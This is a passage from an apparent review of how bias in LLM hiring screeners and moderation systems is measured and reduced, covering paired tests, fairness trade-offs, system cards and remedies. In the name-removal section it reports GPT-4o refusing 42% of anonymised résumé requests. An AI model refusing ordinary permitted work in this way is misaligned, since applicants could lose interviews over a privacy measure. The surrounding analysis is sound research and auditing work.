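Suppose the company allows a callback gap of up to 1 point and a difference of up to 3 points in false-positive rates. Version 1 passes on both. Version 2's false-positive rates differ by 7 points, with an interval of 5 to 9, so it clearly fails. Its callback gap of 1.2 points is harder to judge. If 5% of the pairs are discordant, the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.8 points, and the company would need about 48,000 pairs to show that a gap of 1.2 points exceeds the limit. The company therefore also needs a rule for unsettled results. Treating them as failures is the cautious choice, since the old version is still available.

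The table also shows group B's false-negative rate falling from 22% to 20%, but this improvement may not be real. The set has only 100 violating posts by group B, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

OpenAI follows part of this routine in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the report on the model's tests published at release. It lists safety scores by type of content for four successive models and uses a paired McNemar test to mark significant changes from the previous production model. OpenAI marks the drop in the score for sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806, as significant. It does not mark the larger drop in the score for hate, from 0.904 to 0.827, probably because that test had fewer prompts. These scores cover types of content, not groups of people, but the same layout would work for a callback gap.

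Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual increase in bias. If the callback gap grows by 0.3 points at every release, no single increase may look alarming, but after ten releases the gap has grown by 3 points. Setting a fixed limit on the gap itself catches this gradual growth.

Monitoring real use is much less precise than a paired test. With 500 applicants a month from each of two groups and selection rates near 30%, the margin of error on the monthly gap is about 5.7 points. With a full year of data, it is still 1.6 points. But monitoring can reveal problems that the paired test's fixed set of résumés misses, such as a reaction to a college or phrase not included in the set. If the real gap widens while the paired result doesn't change, either the applicants have changed or the model is reacting to something outside the set.

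A platform can't tell from its flag rates which flags were wrong, so people have to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged posts. The platform also may not know which demographic groups its users belong to, in which case it can only compare posts by dialect or by the group they mention.

### False alarms and worn-out test sets

Checking one model repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many models at once does. At the 5% significance level, a year of independent weekly checks has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A team that investigates several alarms and finds nothing will start to ignore them.

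One remedy is to retest each alarm on fresh pairs and act only if they also show a significant gap in the same direction. This cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 6%, but the company also misses more real gaps. If each check detects a given gap 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the second set of pairs should be larger than the first.

Tuning causes the opposite problem, in which a test misses real bias. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true callback gap of 1.5 points, and tests them all on 1,000 pairs. Chance moves each measured gap by about 0.7 points in either direction. If those errors are independent, the best-looking version will show a gap of around 0.2 points, and the developer will announce that it has nearly eliminated the bias, though the true gap is still 1.5 points. This can happen even if the developer never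 trains on the test. Training on it would be worse, because a model can learn to treat the listed names alike without changing how it responds to dialect or club memberships.

The usual protection is a held-out set that nobody uses to develop or choose a model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in a test of resistance to known attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also replaced older safety tests on which recent models scored too well for the results to be informative.

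Replacing a test, however, makes it harder to compare scores over time. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. A company that updates its paired set should therefore run both the old and new models once on each version of the set, so that it can tell whether a smaller gap comes from a fairer model or an easier test.

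### Why some measures can't all be equal

A company usually cannot achieve equality on every bias measure at once, so it has to choose among them. A dispute over COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, showed this. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as their White counterparts. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both races.

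Both findings can hold at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected them with an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the false-negative rate. The base rate, p, is the share of cases that are actually positive, such as defendants who reoffend or posts that break the rules. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

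Suppose a moderation system reviews 1,000 posts that mention group A, 200 of them abusive, and 1,000 that mention group B, 100 of them abusive. In each set, it catches 80% of the abuse, and 80% of its flags are correct. It therefore wrongly flags 40 harmless posts about group A and 20 about group B. The false-positive rate is 40/800, or 5%, for group A and 20/900, or 2.2%, for group B. Harmless posts about group A are flagged more often because a larger share of the posts about that group are abusive.

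The platform could bring group B's rate up to 5% by wrongly flagging 45 posts instead of 20. But then only 80 of the 125 flags (64%) on posts about group B would be correct, and a reviewer would have good reason to trust those flags less.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of each group's posts scored 0.7 are abusive; the average score of abusive posts is the same in both groups; and the average score of acceptable posts is the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

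The reason is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If abusive posts average x and acceptable posts average y in both groups, then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too, unless the system is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the system is nearly perfect. The result also applies to human moderators.

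#### Choosing a measure

Someone has to decide which inequality to accept, which *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes as a difficult choice for the system's stakeholders. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates as the measure of fairness. It also notes that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between races, so the conflict isn't limited to race.

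For moderation, the choice should probably depend on what happens after a flag. If the system removes posts automatically, the false-positive rate matters more, because it measures how often people lose posts that broke no rules. Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a fixed penalty, the difference between groups in average penalty is the penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If each flag brought a seven-day suspension, under version 2 in the release table group B would lose an average of 0.7 days per acceptable post and group A 0.21. If a person checks every flag first, calibration matters more, because the reviewer needs a score to mean the same thing for every group.

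An employer often can't calculate error rates for its hiring decisions because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates better suited to employment, where law or policy may call for them. But equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment of the same résumé, so an employer still needs the paired test.

The theorem doesn't justify many of the gaps reported in this literature. In a paired test, both groups have identical qualifications, so their base rates are equal by construction and the theorem doesn't require a gap. The same is true of Wang and Song's test, which put seven groups into the same sentences. In the release table, a tenth of each group's posts break the rules, so base rates can't explain why version 2 wrongly flags 3% of one group's posts and 10% of the other's. Where base rates do differ, a company can use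 the equation to calculate how much of the gap they account for, and it should have to explain the rest. It should also check who measured the base rate, because annotators who misread a dialect as abusive will inflate it.

### Ranking, calibration and abstention by group

Platforms often let a system decide clear cases and send doubtful ones to people, which works only if the system's confidence is reliable for every group. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tested this reliability in DistilBERT, a small language model, using the Civil Comments dataset. Surana trained the model on 160,000 comments and tested it on 20,000, of which 18,217 mentioned no identity group.

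Surana compared three training methods. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare groups. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight towards the group the model currently performs worst on. The table gives results for comments that mention White people, the group with the largest gap in error rates under ordinary training.

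| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Ranking, harmless comments about White people against toxic comments naming no group | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Calibration error, no group named | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Extra calibration error, White people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Harmless comments about White people scored above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

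A ranking score is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the score and the actual share of toxic comments, measured in 15 score bands.

Reweighting improved the ranking for all eight groups but made the scores less reliable. Group DRO removed any clear difference in calibration between groups, mainly by making the scores unreliable for all of them. An audit that tracked only ranking would have recorded both methods as improvements and missed the harmless comments that moved above 0.99, where a platform might remove them automatically. One of these, a remark that the police shoot White people about half as often as Black people, rose from 0.68 under ordinary training to 0.99 under reweighting. The 3.8% is probably only about seven comments, so the exact percentage is not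 very informative.

Under ordinary training, abstention, in which the model passes its least confident cases to a person, cut the average error rate from 5.35% to 0.75% when the model decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about. But the error rate for comments about White people was still 11.4 points higher than for comments that named no group, down from 19.9 points. The model made many of its errors on comments about White people with high confidence, so it didn't pass them to a person. Under group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more.

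Surana's claim that ordinary training is miscalibrated for every group is weaker than it looks, because small samples inflate calibration error. If a band holds five comments and half of such comments are toxic in the long run, the observed share will be off by about 19 points on average, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The largest extra calibration error (0.134) was for Jewish people, and the set had only 83 comments about them to spread over 15 bands. Resampling the same comments, as Surana did for his intervals, doesn't remove this inflation. The comparison between training methods is more convincing, because the extra error tripled on the same 276 comments about White people.

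Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two fairness methods. That seems right for a platform where people review every flag, but doubtful for one that removes high-scoring posts automatically. His results also should not be assumed to hold for other kinds of text, since the ordinary model's ranking score fell from 0.940 to 0.564 when he ran it on HateXplain's social media posts.

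### What developers publish

In the largest published study by a developer, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether OpenAI's models treat users differently according to their names. They call this first-person fairness, in contrast to fairness towards people a model judges, such as job applicants. The study did not measure bias in hiring or moderation. Eloundou and colleagues chose to focus on users because people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and because OpenAI's rules prohibited some high-stakes automated decisions.

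The researchers took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated answers to each under different names. Another language model then compared pairs of answers, without being told which name each answer was for, and judged whether giving one to a man and the other to a woman would reflect a harmful stereotype. Hiding this information was important because the grader labeled nearly every difference a stereotype when it was given the names.

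Eloundou and colleagues also allowed for random variation. Suppose half of the answers to a request for project ideas suggest education and half suggest engineering, whatever the user's name. A quarter of the pairs will then suggest education to the woman and engineering to the man, and a quarter will do the reverse. They subtracted one rate from the other, so a model like this scores zero.

Across random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models, but some tasks had higher rates. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

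They also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards preferred answers. The bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. The hiring studies lack this kind of before-and-after comparison, but this one concerns stereotypes in chat, so it doesn't show how the same training affects a callback gap.

The study covered two genders and four races, and the grader agreed with human raters less about race than about gender. Changing only the name also leaves out differences in how people write. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested the effect of dialect on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and typing errors widened the gap.

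OpenAI has kept a smaller first-person test in its system cards, including those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In the GPT-5.6 version, a user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o grades the differences between the responses. The set has just over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini showed high rates of bias on them. OpenAI divides the result by ten because it considers these prompts about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic.

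That choice of prompts makes newer models look less biased than they are, because a model that shows bias on different prompts from GPT-4o-mini would do better on this set even if it were equally biased overall. Dividing by ten also assumes that the ratio between hard and ordinary prompts is the same for every model. The test compares only male and female names, so it can't detect a difference by race.

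One of Anthropic's system cards lists three different tests under the heading of bias: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the political test checks whether the model gives opposing political views equal depth and engagement. This test does not measure how the model treats protected groups.

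BBQ is closer to the subject. In one of its questions, an Asian man has been caught with heroin and a Black man is there as his drug counsellor, and the model has to say who uses drugs. A model that relies on a racial stereotype gets it wrong. But even a model that answers all such questions correctly can prefer one of two identical résumés because of the name on it, in a task where no answer is marked as correct. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic summarises the bias and integrity results as similar to those of its earlier models.

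None of these tests has a model choose between job applicants or moderate posts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows how the model's fairy tales vary with the user's name, but a vendor that builds a résumé screener on the model has to measure the callback gap itself.

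## What reduces bias once a test has found it

A vendor that finds a callback gap in its screener can change the prompt, the model, the résumés, the cutoff or the way people check the results. Most vendors will probably start with the prompt, because adding a sentence takes almost no work and can be done with any model.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

Early results suggested that instructing the model could remove nearly all of the bias. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 yes-or-no decisions, from job offers to parole. Each question described one person, and varying that person's age, race and gender produced 9,450 versions in all. Without added instructions, the model tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and to disfavour people over 60.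 Telling it that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination before answering, removed most of these differences, whichever group they favoured.

A real screening prompt contains much more than one paragraph about one person. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed the earlier result on real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns and added one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement on fairness, and the gaps stayed close to zero. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

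The anti-bias instructions stopped working when Meta's culture page was added to the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with some individual instructions. They consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the page's passages about people from varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged this, left gaps of similar size.

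The simple test may also have made the instructions look more effective than they were. The four open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in that test, which left few decisions close enough for a name to change the outcome. With the added context, they accepted between 40% and 83%. Mistral had both the largest fall in acceptance, from 87% to 40%, and the largest rise in bias.

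The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason in any of the biased settings. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name. One described about 20 years of mostly military IT work. The model recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, calling the skills transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format and a lack of experience in modern technology companies. One such pair could be chance, but in this setting the model recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often overall.

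Instructions can fail in a simple test too. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had a model rewrite 60 American résumés in the standard Japanese format and put 12 male and 12 female names on each. Five models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at fictional Japanese companies. Women scored 0.162 points higher on average. Adding an instruction in Japanese to disregard the name and gender completely, and not to infer one from the other, reduced the women's advantage by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction clearly didn't eliminate the advantage, though the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 40%. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

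#### Asking for reasons

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two instructions on 120 résumés with older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. One required the model to explain its judgment, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly. Neither instruction reliably reduced gender bias.

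Asking for reasons also cut the share of candidates the models hired by 15% to 40%, depending on how the résumé signalled gender and whether the prompt included the sentence about values. An employer that added the request only to reduce bias would therefore reject many more people, and different candidates would become borderline.

The sentence about values may have backfired in GPT-3.5. When the résumés had gender-neutral names followed by pronouns, the model's hiring decisions showed no detectable gender difference before the researchers added the sentence (p = 0.26), but a statistically significant one afterward (p < 10⁻⁸⁰). The model may have interpreted "diversity" as a request to favour some candidates, though nobody tested that explanation.

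Gerszberg and colleagues' measure of bias makes it hard to tell whether a prompt partly reduced bias. The measure averages 1 − p over comparisons between genders, where p is the p-value of a statistical test. With 3,000 decisions for each gender and hiring rates near 50%, gaps of 10 and 5 percentage points both give p-values close to zero. Both would score about 1.00, so a prompt that halved the gap would appear to have done nothing.

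Results conflict on whether asking a model for its reasoning reduces bias. In Karvonen and Marks' test with Meta's culture page, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the measurable race gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%. Tan and colleagues report that asking for explanations may amplify bias. The effect seems to depend on the rest of the prompt, so asking for reasoning isn't a dependable remedy.

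Instructions are still worth trying, particularly for groups that developers have paid less attention to. In a small test by Glazko and colleagues, instructions about disability reduced GPT-4's bias, except in the trials on depression. An employer should test the complete prompt it plans to use, including the paragraph about the company.

### Editing what the model represents

The remedy Karvonen and Marks propose changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which researchers can picture as a point in space. If activations for texts about men and texts about women tend to lie on opposite sides, the line between the two groups' averages gives a direction that roughly represents gender.

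Affine concept editing moves every activation to the same position along that direction and leaves the rest of it alone. It has four steps, which the researchers repeat for race and gender at every layer:

1. Run the model on texts that signal each of two groups, and average the activations to get r₊ and r₋.
2. Find the direction between the averages: u = (r₊ − r₋)/(σ + ε), rescaled to length 1. Here σ is the standard deviation of each number in the activations, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
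3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = (r₊·u + r₋·u)/2. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which gives a point's position along u.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

To edit race and gender together, the researchers subtract one such correction for each.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and both have the same standard deviation. The average activation is (5, 5) for texts with White names and (2, 1) for texts with Black names. The difference is (3, 4), which becomes u = (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling to length 1. The averages lie at positions 7 and 2 along this direction, so the midpoint b is 4.5.

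A résumé with a White name now produces the activation (6, 3). Its position along u is 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6, which is 1.5 above the midpoint of 4.5. The edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (5.1, 1.8). The same résumé with a Black name produces (4.5, 1), at position 3.5, which is 1 below the midpoint. The edit adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and also gives (5.1, 1.8). The later layers therefore receive the same numbers for both names and can't treat them differently.

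The edit works perfectly here because the two activations differ only along u. If the Black name had produced (4.5, 1.5), the edit would have given (4.86, 1.98), and the model could still have told the names apart. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so some difference is likely to remain.

Moving the activations to the midpoint also changes them less than erasing the direction does. Erasing it would move the first activation to position 0, at (2.4, −1.8), far from where either group's activations normally lie. When Karvonen and Marks tried erasure, it badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, some of which stopped giving valid answers.

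#### What the edit achieved and cost

The edit reduced the race and gender gaps to below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all of them. It worked on real résumés with company context, although Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from short, machine-written descriptions. It also reduced the preference for applicants with ties to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. They report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed only about half the race bias in two smaller models and generalised poorly to new prompts.

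The side effects of reducing bias varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted in the setting with company context.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
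| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, a small loss for most of the models. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model picks candidates, so the effect on screening quality is unknown.

Removing bias can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in acceptance in Gemma-3 12B, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. If the edit had made the model treat everyone like the most-favoured group, average acceptance would have risen by about half the race gap plus half the gender gap. The race gaps in these models were at most 11 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller, so the rise should have been no more than about 11 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient in general. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to choose a new cutoff after applying the edit.

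This edit requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer of GPT or Claude could make it, but an employer using the model through a commercial service can't. The experiment also covered only Black and White candidates, and only men and women, so a direction found from these groups may not reduce bias against Asian, older or disabled applicants.

### Removing names

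Name removal works with any model, and it works completely if the name is the only cue to a person's group. Hoffstedde and colleagues used software from OpenAI to replace the names on the Japanese résumés with a placeholder, and it missed none. The women's advantage fell from 0.139 points to 0.004.

That result was almost guaranteed, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name, and removing it made them identical. The remaining difference was random variation. Even at a temperature of zero, the models gave different scores to about 17% of these identical pairs. The experiment shows that the name caused the original gap, but not that a screener would treat real men and women alike without names, because models can infer a person's group from other details in a résumé.

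GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety filter. If a hiring system treats a refusal as a rejection, applicants could lose interviews because of a privacy measure. A more ordinary label, such as a candidate number, might avoid the problem, but the researchers didn't test one.

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has hidden names, photos and gender from its recruiters since 2021. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study at the portal, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that recruiters who searched its CV database without AI still contacted women at 0.81 times the rate of men. This gap doesn't prove that recruiters treated women differently, since the comparison includes every CV online and some of the jobs may call for skills that more men have. But it shows that hiding names doesn't ensure equal selection.

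Jobindex also stopped asking new users for their gender, which made bias harder to measure. Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names, a method that gave an answer for 94.5% of the people they tested it on. An employer that removes names from résumés should therefore store them, along with any voluntary demographic answers, in a separate file that an auditor can read but the screener can't.

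### Further training

A developer can also continue training a model on examples chosen to reduce the bias. The most direct method is to train it on many pairs of texts that differ only in a demographic cue, with the same correct answer for both, so that it learns to ignore the cue. This changes the model itself, so the effect doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt.

There is little evidence that training reduces bias in hiring models. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Match Score, which the vendor Eightfold built for hiring, was more accurate and less biased than the general-purpose models. The paper concludes that developers needn't choose between accuracy and low bias. That is plausible, but Match Score is a different system from the models it was compared with. Isolating the effect of training would require testing the same model before and after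 it.

Results outside hiring are mixed. Training on template sentences seems to have reduced bias in OpenAI's moderation service for most group names, but not for sexual orientation. Training models to reduce gender bias made some of their other biases worse. A vendor that retrains a model therefore needs to test for bias on many more traits than the one it targeted, and to repeat the tests when it changes models.

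### Changing the cutoff

An employer could change how it uses the scores without changing the model. Suppose a model scores every applicant from group B 3 points too low, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80. Lowering the cutoff to 77 for group B would cancel the penalty exactly.

Real penalties are less uniform. The version of GPT-3.5 that An and colleagues tested marked Black men down and Black women up, so a lower cutoff for all Black applicants would have helped the men but added to the women's advantage. If a gap in selection rates comes from a difference in relevant qualifications, as in the certificate example, a lower cutoff would favour some applicants over others with the same qualifications.

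The larger obstacle to using separate cutoffs is legal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court might have to decide whether a language model's rating of a résumé counts as such a test, but the general ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex would probably apply anyway. Employers would also need to know each applicant's group when deciding.

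A rule that is the same for everyone avoids much of this problem. If the cutoff is 80 and the penalty is never more than 3 points, anyone the penalty pushed below the cutoff scored between 77 and 80. The employer can have a person read every application in that range, from all groups, without seeing the score. This takes reading time, and it helps only if the reader is less biased than the model.

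Some systems balance the list of candidates by gender before a recruiter sees it. Kaya and Bogers describe a study in which balancing reduced bias in the final choices for some professions but not for those where people had strong preferences. Balancing also deliberately uses gender, so an employer should get legal advice before trying it.

Platforms have more freedom in setting thresholds, because they can base them on a post's content without knowing who wrote it. A platform could require a higher score before it removes a post containing a commonly reclaimed slur. It would then wrongly remove fewer friendly posts but miss more abuse that uses the same word.

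### Reference material from the people affected

Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt closed only part of the gap in missed abuse of women, and no definition can explain why a seemingly mild remark offends a particular community. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tried to supply that knowledge about two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma people.

Over about a month, 22 members of the two communities collected 132 examples of speech that they found insensitive and that the majority often considers harmless. They explained each example using scripture, history, human-rights documents and their own lives. In one example, a writer mocks people who guard Hindu idols and offers to help if anyone needs the idols broken. Its explanations describe what idols mean in Hindu worship.

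Mod-Guide uses retrieval-augmented generation. When someone enters a post, the program converts it into an embedding, finds the most similar passages in the collection and gives them to GPT-4 along with the post. GPT-4 then writes feedback in Bengali. The communities can correct or extend the collection at any time without retraining the model, and readers can trace the feedback to its source.

In one example, a post told people who want the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where many Chakma live, that they had no idea how little they knew. Without the community's explanations, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or insensitive in the post. With them, it described the post as potentially dismissive and suggested more respectful wording. An expert on Indigenous rights judged the second answer more accurate. But GPT-4 did not comment on another post's vulgar slang about Indigenous women, with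 or without the explanations.

The evaluation was too small to show how well the system works. Two experts reviewed the feedback on ten posts, and 15 users chose the answers they found most useful. A statistical test found that the explanations changed GPT-4's answers, but this does not show that the answers improved. The test posts came from the collection the system searches, so the system could look up the community's explanation of the post it was judging. Das and colleagues do not report false-positive or false-negative rates.

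The design could also increase wrong flags. Because the collection contains only insensitive speech, a harmless post about Hindu idols will probably retrieve an explanation of why another post about idols was offensive. Adding acceptable examples on the same subjects, including friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, would let the model compare a new post with both kinds. The approach is promising for the kind of implicit abuse that moderation services miss most, but it has not yet been shown to reduce errors on new posts.

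### Putting a person in charge

Many employers rely on a recruiter to catch the model's mistakes. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review, though other polls suggest that such review is less common.

The university's experiment suggests that human review can leave nearly all of a model's bias in place. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Two were White men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other. The participants chose first without advice, then with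 recommendations from a simulated AI. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Reviewers who chose more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
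| No White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Reviewers copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only a little. The moderate levels are more realistic because the researchers based them on simulations with three embedding models. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Even people who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended no White applicants.

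The experiment probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four serious candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who used the recommendation as a tie-breaker wasn't choosing anyone worse. In real hiring, a recruiter may notice that the model has passed over a clearly better applicant. But a name is most likely to affect the model's decision in borderline cases, so the result applies to the cases that matter most.

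Training reviewers had a modest and uncertain effect. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times in a sorting task to measure how closely a person associates, say, a race with high status. Afterwards, their preference for Black or Hispanic men in high-status jobs was about 13 points higher. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for using such tests to reduce bias.

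#### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

Kaya and Bogers found a better result in real use. They analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recommendation system listed 100 candidates, and recruiters could consult the list or skip it and do their own search. The figures below are women's selection rate divided by men's, so 1 means equal rates.

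| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found by searching | 0.88 |

Recruiters' choices clearly improved on the AI's list here. It is less certain that recruiters do better with the list than without it, because they decided when to use it, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the job. The jobs for which they used it may therefore have had more or fewer suitable women available than the other jobs. The system also matched CVs to jobs and was not a chatbot, so its bias may differ from that of the models in the paired tests.

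Wilson and colleagues' participants chose among five people, each shown with the AI's recommendation, whereas Jobindex's recruiters could search more than 180,000 CVs. The candidates those recruiters found by searching included more women than those they took from the list. Review is therefore more likely to help if recruiters can see applicants whom the model ranked low. Asking recruiters for their own judgement before showing them the model's output might help too, though neither study tested this. Glazko and colleagues cite research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI sometimes deferred to inconsistent advice, so distrust alone is poor protection against bad advice.

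### Retesting after the fix

A remedy needs a held-out test of its own, with contexts and groups that played no part in building it.

| Remedy | What the new test should include |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The employer's full prompt, its real selectivity, and cues other than names |
| Activation editing | Other occupations, and groups for which nobody calculated a direction |
| Name removal | Résumés that signal a group through languages, clubs or colleges, and a count of refusals |
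| Further training | Phrases and traits missing from the training examples |
| Changed cutoff | A later set of applicants |
| Community reference material | New posts, harmless posts on the same subjects, and posts about other communities |
| Human review | Planted biased recommendations, to see how many the reviewers correct |

The test also has to be large enough to detect an improvement. If 5% of 2,000 résumé pairs get different decisions, the margin of error on the callback gap is about 1 point. The margin on the difference between the gaps before and after the remedy is about 1.4 points if their errors are independent. A fall from 2 points to 1 could therefore easily be due to chance, even though the first gap would be statistically significant and the second barely so.

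Test results should include the acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups, because a screener that rejects everyone has no gap. Karvonen and Marks had this problem when Claude 4 Sonnet, instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates, rejected nearly all of them. They had to use an older model for one test and a less strict instruction for another. A vendor that reported only the gap could have presented a screener that rejected nearly everyone as a success.

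For systems that rank candidates, testing with several metrics is safer than relying on one. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) tested 100 candidates for five jobs with ten demographic changes to their résumés. Scores and places at the top of the list stayed within the set limits for every change, but two ranking metrics gave borderline results. One of these results came from the neutral baseline, so not every shift in rank indicates bias.

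## Legally required audits and the lawsuits behind them

Most employers can choose whether to test a screener for bias. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit for some tools, and the employer must publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law to require such audits of commercial software. The audit compares selection rates across groups of applicants, so it measures differential outcomes, while a paired test measures differential treatment.

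### Which tools the New York law covers

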